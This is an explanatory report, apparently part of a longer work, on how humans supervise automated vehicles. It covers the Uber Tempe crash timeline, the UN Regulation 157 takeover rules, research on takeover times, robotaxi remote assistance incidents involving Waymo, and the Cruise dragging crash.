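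The timings below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | Radar detected Herzberg, outside the car's path |
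| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Predicted that it would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Switched between these two predictions |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Predicted that it would ride along the next lane |
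| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Found it partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | Found it fully in the car's path, judged the situation an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the pedestrian. Until a fifth of a second before impact, the car was slowing only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

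Some widely repeated details of the crash come from *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which the NTSB published in May 2018. According to that report, the system first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and recognized an emergency at 1.3 seconds. The report also stated that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer drove and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. According to the final report, however, the system could brake hard in some emergencies, and it did sound an alert, though far too late to help.

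### Why the changing labels mattered

The sensors followed Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's movement from the object's previous positions and a typical goal for objects of that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's previous positions and treated her as a new object. An "unknown object" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. After each change, the software needed at least one more observation before it could estimate her movement, and by then the classification had often changed again.

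Even if Uber's software had correctly labelled the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it did not assign that goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could predict such a movement only if it continuously recognised someone as a pedestrian and observed them walking. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course included them, so the company had good reason to expect them.

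### One second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a *jerk* (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this *action suppression*. The operator could also take over during that second, but the system did not alert them when it began.

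If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

This sequence has a problem even in theory. If avoiding an obstacle requires more than the maximum braking now, it will require even more after another second of driving towards it, unless the obstacle moves or the first estimate was wrong. The system could therefore brake hard after the suppression only if the danger had decreased in the meantime.

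In Tempe the danger did not lessen while the system suppressed its response. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The system therefore detected the emergency when the car had barely enough room to stop, and then waited for most of the remaining time.

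Earlier braking could still have reduced the impact speed. However, suppression was not the only obstacle, because at a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

| Braking from 22 metres away | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened in Tempe | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking with the jerk limit at the time | 56 km/h |
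| Immediate braking with the jerk limit that Uber adopted later | 38 km/h |

The last two rows assume that the brakes respond immediately and slow the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared. They suggest that removing the one-second wait would have helped only a little unless Uber also let the car brake more abruptly.

### Uber's two reasons

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard in moving traffic for a hazard that doesn't exist may be hit from behind. This was a reasonable concern. Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these, if any, followed unnecessary braking, but it accepts that a short suppression may be technically reasonable.

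This argument is weaker in Herzberg's case because the sensors had been detecting something for 4.4 seconds when suppression began, which was strong evidence that the object was real. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which could have distinguished her from a false alarm.

Uber also assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a real hazard and act. The one-second pause could help only an operator who had already seen the pedestrian. Someone who first noticed the danger when the pause began, and took 1.5 seconds to react, would still be reacting when it ended. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to brake.

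An operator watching the road would probably have seen Herzberg much earlier. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, she was about 74 metres ahead and had just entered the lane next to the car's. The road was lit, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. That estimate may be slightly low, because the agency seems to have assumed that braking had to start 2.1 seconds before impact, the time a full stop takes. A braking car covers less ground in 2.1 seconds than one that keeps its speed, so the operator could have braked somewhat later and still stopped in time.

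The assumption was thus fairly sound for an attentive operator, but Uber had no good grounds for assuming that its operators were attentive.

### Where the operator was looking

A camera inside the car showed that the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She had put her phone there, and a television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

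She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but its data showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash.

The NTSB called her behaviour a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. A more reliable system can therefore make the problem worse. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

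Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal. The cars had cameras, but supervisors usually watched the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them, so it knew before the crash that some operators were not watching the road. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

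Uber had also removed the second operator from the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, made notes on a laptop. After introducing the tablet, the company combined the two jobs, which let it put more test cars on the road. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the operator to watch television.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Toxicology tests suggested that drugs may have impaired Herzberg's judgement. The ranking of these causes is open to dispute. The operator broke a clear rule, but Uber had made monitoring the automation its main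 protection against a collision, and the NTSB itself writes that "humans are very poor at this task".

### The safeguard that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

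Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to leave its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfectly working sensors. Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 miles per hour (69 km/h), slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

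### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its tests on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed them in December 2018, after changing the software and its supervision of operators.

- The software kept an object's previous positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing.
- Action suppression was gone. The system braked even if it could only reduce the severity of a collision, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.
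- Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its own radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.
- Two people rode in each car. A camera sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This is limited evidence, because the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression. But by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result does not rule out the false alarms it had feared at 72 km/h.

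### When the driver may look away

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so it would not have allowed one on the street in Tempe.

The regulation entered into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, which in practice restricted its use to traffic jams. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

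The driver may watch a film on the car's screen but must remain available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If fewer than two kinds of evidence have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds, the car gives a warning. If the driver still does not react, the car must request a takeover within 15 seconds of the warning.

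### The ten seconds, step by step

The regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. Suppose that the lane markings disappear at some roadworks. The handover then proceeds as follows.

1. The car issues the request as soon as it detects the problem, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It turns off any film on its screen.
2. It keeps driving, and may slow down. After four seconds at the latest, it must make the request more insistent and add a vibration or similar physical signal.
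3. If the driver has not taken over, the car may begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre* ten seconds after the request at the earliest. It switches on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can still take over until then. Once the car has stopped, it must not drive off again without manual input.

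At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that keeps its speed covers 361 metres in the first ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops after about 19 seconds and 524 metres. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue its request early enough that it can still stop before it gets there.

The ten-second minimum does not apply if the car or its driving system has a severe failure. The car may then begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

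A collision risk is also too urgent for a ten-second handover. Under the regulation, a collision is *imminent* if the car cannot avoid it by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, this applies to a stationary obstacle less than about 130 metres away. If a lorry loses its load 100 metres ahead, the car must carry out an *emergency manoeuvre*, which can mean full braking, swerving, or both. It does not wait for the driver and may delay the driver's takeover until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or block the driver's steering or pedal input if it detects that this input would cause an imminent collision.

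Uber's system held back the brakes when a situation required very hard braking, and relied on the operator. United Nations rules instead require a Level 3 car to brake hard by itself in such a situation, even when braking can only reduce the severity of the collision. Someone watching a film cannot take over within a second or two, so without this rule the car would have no protection against sudden hazards.

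### How quickly people take over

The largest summary of the evidence on takeover times, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019), is a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. People took longer if they were holding a phone or other device, or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, or if the request included a sound or a vibration. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so the slowest drivers may take dangerously long even when the average seems tolerable.

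Ten seconds is much longer than the 2.7-second average, but many of these experiments confronted people with an obstacle a few seconds away, which made them hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers in a simulator take over at their own pace, and the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car under Regulation 157 would have started to brake while some of those drivers were still preparing to take over. They may have been able to respond faster, since nothing was forcing them to hurry.

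Takeover time usually measures when people first touch the controls or start to steer or brake, not when they understand the traffic around them, which takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes of 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the positions and speeds of the other cars. Their reconstructions of position stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who has just looked up may therefore know that a car is in the next lane but not that it is approaching fast.

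Newer evidence from real roads supports this. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) used a car in which a hidden human driver imitated the automation. When asked to take over, the 30 participants tended to look first at the instrument panel. They took more than 15 seconds to return to looking at the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels 542 metres in 15 seconds.

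### Hands, eyes and understanding

Watching a driver's hands and eyes isn't enough to establish that the driver is ready to intervene, because a driver can touch the steering wheel and look at the road without realising that they need to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues tested drivers on a track with a highly reliable assistance system that they had to supervise. After half an hour, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with it. The drivers were supervising the system rather than responding to a takeover request, so the percentage doesn't apply directly to Level 3 cars.

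Regulation 157 partly takes this into account. During a takeover request, holding the wheel is not enough to switch the system off. The car must also confirm that the driver is attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or if their head is turned towards the driving task. This rules out someone who grabs the wheel while still reading a message, but a camera can't check whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle behind the car.

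The ten-second period therefore protects slow drivers better than hasty ones. If a driver does nothing for nine seconds, the car keeps driving. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds and looks ahead may receive full control at once, with only those two seconds to take in the scene. A longer minimum period would not help this driver. It might help more if the car kept assisting for several seconds after the handover, but the regulation largely rules this out, because it doesn't let the car switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. This restriction is sensible because a driver who thinks the car is still steering may not steer. The regulation does allow the car to reduce steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

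Few private cars have had the kind of automated driving that Regulation 157 allows. In Germany, BMW introduced a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in 2024, and Mercedes-Benz raised the limit of its Drive Pilot to 95 km/h in 2025. In January 2026 the press reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class and concentrate on a Level 2 system, which, unlike Drive Pilot, requires the driver to watch the road.

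### Monitors without a steering wheel

Like Uber, some robotaxi companies have put an employee in the car as a temporary safeguard, but not always in the driver's seat. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, its safety monitors sat in the front passenger seat. Passengers' videos showed that the monitors could use the touchscreen to make the car pull over or stop in its lane. They had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them, so they could not drive around an obstacle.

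A stop button of this kind is useful if the car is about to hit a reversing van at walking pace. At normal city speeds, the car travels many metres before the monitor can touch the screen. Stopping may also be the wrong response to a vehicle approaching from behind or from the side. Later in 2025, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways, where the ability to steer matters more.

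In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no monitor in the car. On those rides, nobody on board has the job of watching the road, and a company employee can intervene only remotely.

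## Robotaxis that ask a remote person before proceeding

Robotaxis encounter scenes that their software can't interpret, such as a lane full of furniture. Most robotaxi companies use *remote assistance*, in which a distant employee gives the car information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) stays in control. The car initiates each request, so the employee doesn't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, as Uber's operator in Tempe was supposed to do. But if the software misreads a scene and doesn't detect the error, it won't request help.

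### From the question to the answer

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro also replied by letter. The companies describe broadly similar procedures.

1. The car's software cannot settle how to proceed, and the car slows down or stops.
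2. The car sends live images of the scene to an operations centre, together with a question or a proposed plan.
3. The request goes to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, and then follows, delays or rejects it.

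According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo's cars also send questions when they could confidently continue without help, and they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies, for example when a stopped van drives off. Waymo also describes a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if no remote answer comes, for instance by pulling off the motorway. A Motional car that gets no answer remains stopped in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone out to it. Remote agents also have duties after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

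### When the distant person drives

In *remote driving*, a distant person directly controls the steering, brakes or accelerator. Tesla permits this only as a last resort. Under the rules in Tesla's letter, an operator may take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

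The low speed limit makes sense because the video and the operator's commands both arrive late. Tesla did not give Markey its delays, but suppose for illustration that the video takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. At 16 km/h the car travels 8 metres before it starts to brake, and at 50 km/h it travels 25 metres. Steering is even harder than braking, because the car has already moved from the position the operator saw by the time each correction reaches it.

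The other six companies say their staff do not drive remotely, but Waymo has a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a stationary Waymo car in Austin, Texas, requested help and received a wrong answer, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

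At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended the two stop-sign arms on the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The Waymo car, which was empty, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

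Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers. No crash occurred.

The Waymo car was obeying the law before it asked, and if no one had answered, it would have lost perhaps a minute. Asking could help only if the signals were off and the car was blocking traffic for no reason. If the signals were on, a correct answer would leave the car where it was, and a wrong one would send it past children who might be about to cross.

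A wrong "No" is therefore much more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it can let the car proceed when it should stay stopped, whereas a wrong "Yes" only delays it. Releasing a factory robot's emergency stop does not restart the robot, but in Austin a "No" from a person about 1,800 kilometres away was enough to set the car moving.

How much weight an answer deserves depends on what the car already knows. Suppose that the car's software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. Neither figure comes from Waymo. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active after a "No" is

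0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That 16% is far too high for driving past a school bus, even though the agent is right 98% of the time. If the car had started out undecided, at 50%, the result would be 2%. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%, but only if the two agents' mistakes were independent, which they would not be if both were looking at the same poor picture.

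### Why the agent may have answered "No"

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so the title of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is too strong. The agent's answer was wrong, but it could have been wrong for several reasons.

The picture may have been misleading, because strobing lights are dark part of the time and glare or video compression can hide them. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been working with the school district on tests to better understand the stop arms' lighting patterns. This explanation would also have to account for the arms themselves, which were extended in clear daylight.

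The picture may also have been out of date. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, too short to matter when a bus stands still for many seconds, but a median does not rule out an occasional frozen image. The NTSB's account does not give the time between question and answer.

The agent may instead have looked too briefly. Waymo measures how correct its agents are and how long they take, and timing them could encourage haste. The agent may also have seen another driver pass the bus and concluded that the bus was not loading.

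Finally, the wording combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could refer to either. "Signals" could also mean the indicators, the red lights or the stop arms. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been clearer, but it would not help an agent who could not see the arms.

These explanations call for different remedies, such as better video, more training or a new question. Waymo says it withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. These steps would help only if the agent was at fault. The NTSB's investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

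Austin's school district had reported other violations by Waymo cars, and the company had already recalled its software in December 2025. In November 2026 the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### Can the car reject bad advice?

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that every company claimed its automated driving system would ignore dangerous advice, but says that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this claim.

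The companies' promises varied in strength. Zoox wrote that its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its ADS *can* reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, and that it tests this with every software release. The Austin incident involved a Waymo car, but it contradicts a promise like Zoox's more directly than it contradicts Waymo's.

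The incident also suggests that a car can detect bad advice when its sensors provide evidence against it, such as when an agent suggests a path that a cyclist is blocking. In Austin, the lane beside the bus was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The agent had incorrectly answered a factual question that the car sent because its own perception was uncertain. To reject the answer, the car would have had to rely on that uncertain perception instead, which might have been the better rule for a school bus.

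The companies can reasonably argue that the car remains responsible for driving. Remote assistance is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo says it isn't meant to. If a child had run into the road in Austin, the ADS would have had to brake by itself, whatever the agent had said. No child did, so the incident doesn't show how well the ADS would have braked.

Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers the cars together with their remote staff, so it can't show how safe the cars would be without remote help.

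CBS News quotes Waymo's safety chief as confident that the company's cars outperform human drivers around school buses. He mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the Austin school district, compared with at least two dozen by Waymo cars at the time. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met.

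### What the companies told Senator Markey

The delays below come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's staff. They cover only the time a signal takes to travel one way.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | No figure published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure published |
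| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No figure published |
| Zoox | No figure published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | None given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and 69 metres if an answer takes five seconds in total. For a stationary car waiting for advice, the extra tenth of a second of delay to the Philippines hardly matters. The time the agent takes to look and reply matters more, as does the possibility that the scene changes in the meantime. May Mobility's system addresses part of this problem by blocking expired commands.

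The office's stronger objection is that the companies assume a car can always reach a safe position without advice. If it can't, a late answer leaves the car in an unsafe position, even if the connection is normally fast.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. The agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and receive training in local US road rules, while a team in the United States handles collisions and other complex cases. The other six companies require their agents to have US licences, except for a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a disability.

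Markey's office considers the foreign licences a serious risk and asks whether the agent in the Austin case held a US licence. That agent worked in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation for the mistake. The case shows that agents based in the United States can also make mistakes about school buses, but not whether they make more or fewer mistakes than agents abroad. Comparing the two groups' error rates would settle this better than the licence rule. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. The audit examined training and procedures, and Waymo's summary gives no error rate.

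All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them without an answer. May Mobility wrote that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead people. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, suspects another motive. According to Futurism, she said the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

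Waymo is right that a count of requests is ambiguous, for much the same reason that a robot's intervention rate is a poor measure of safety. But Markey also asked how often a human answer changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would avoid most of the problem, and the companies withheld it too. Motional disclosed that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. This shows that the kind of help its cars need has changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

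In a press release, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for delay, agents' location and qualifications, and reporting.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Some experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

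Waymo gave a different explanation a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. With so many lights out, these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". A backlog formed, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

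City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks handled most of these retrievals, but first responders moved two cars.

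A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). So the overload also blocked the line that people outside the company could use to ask it to move a car. From July 2026, a California law required operators to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds.

SFCTA and KQED both write that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure is probably the number of stops rather than cars, since one car can stall at several junctions. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

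### When questions arrive faster than answers

A simple queue with illustrative numbers shows how a service that normally answers in seconds can fall so far behind. Ten agents serve a district, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. Normally 12 requests arrive each minute, and few cars wait long. Then the traffic lights fail, and 30 arrive each minute.

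If λ requests arrive each minute and the agents can answer μ, the backlog after *t* minutes is

B = (λ − μ) × t

and a new request has to wait about B/μ minutes.

| Time since the lights failed | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 150 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |

The agents are working as fast as before. If the lights come back on after half an hour and requests return to 12 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only eight requests a minute and takes another 37.5 minutes to clear.

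This simple version exaggerates the backlog, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't drive to the next junction and ask again. If the 30 requests a minute come from 400 moving cars, then once 133 of them are waiting, the remaining 267 send only about 20 requests a minute. The agents can keep up with that, so the queue stops growing and the wait levels off at almost seven minutes. But a third of the cars are then standing still at any moment, many of them in the way.

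On a normal day, cars need help at different times, so a few agents can serve a large fleet. A power cut, earthquake or flood creates the same difficulty for hundreds of cars at once. In the example, the company would need 15 agents just to keep up with new requests. The extra five would have little to do on most days, but the company would have to train them before an emergency.

Answering the requests in the order they arrive may not clear the streets either. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out in a post on the power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might approve a car's plan while the car in front was still waiting for an answer. Staff would have to see the whole jam and release the cars in the right sequence.

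### Asking less often

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to their depots in waves. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Having fewer cars in service reduces the number of requests waiting for an agent, provided the company acts before the cars are stuck.

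After the power cut, Waymo revised its emergency procedures and improved its staffing for major incidents. It didn't tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Cummings argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Waymo's main technical change was to make its cars ask remote staff for help less often. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and Wang quotes a Waymo director as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights. This seems sensible, because the cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions, without incident according to Waymo. In the illustrative queue, a car that no longer asks at dark lights adds nothing to the backlog.

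The change removes a human check at each junction and relies more on a general instruction, similar to the rules rover planners approve for a drive they cannot watch. An agent might have noticed a police officer directing traffic at one junction. Now the car has to detect the officer itself or determine that it should still ask an agent. A mistake in the general instruction could also affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas the wrong answer in Austin went to only one car.

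## The Cruise crash of October 2023: a car that stopped and then moved again

The Waymo car in Austin stayed where it was until a remote agent responded to its request for help. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and also requested remote help, but it started moving again before anyone could reply, with the pedestrian still underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors.

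### From the first impact to the final stop

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the causes of the crash and filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's public utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). Most of the times below are Exponent's. The time of the remote connection comes from Koopman, who combined Exponent's timeline with one by a law firm that Cruise had also hired.

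| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian stepped into the crossing, ahead of the robotaxi |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the next lane, in the path of a Nissan with a human driver |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software ordered braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h |
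| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Its traction control responded to a spinning wheel |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registered a fault and began to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest |

During the last seven seconds, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries. She had entered the crossing against a red signal, and oncoming traffic had kept her from leaving it. The police considered the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

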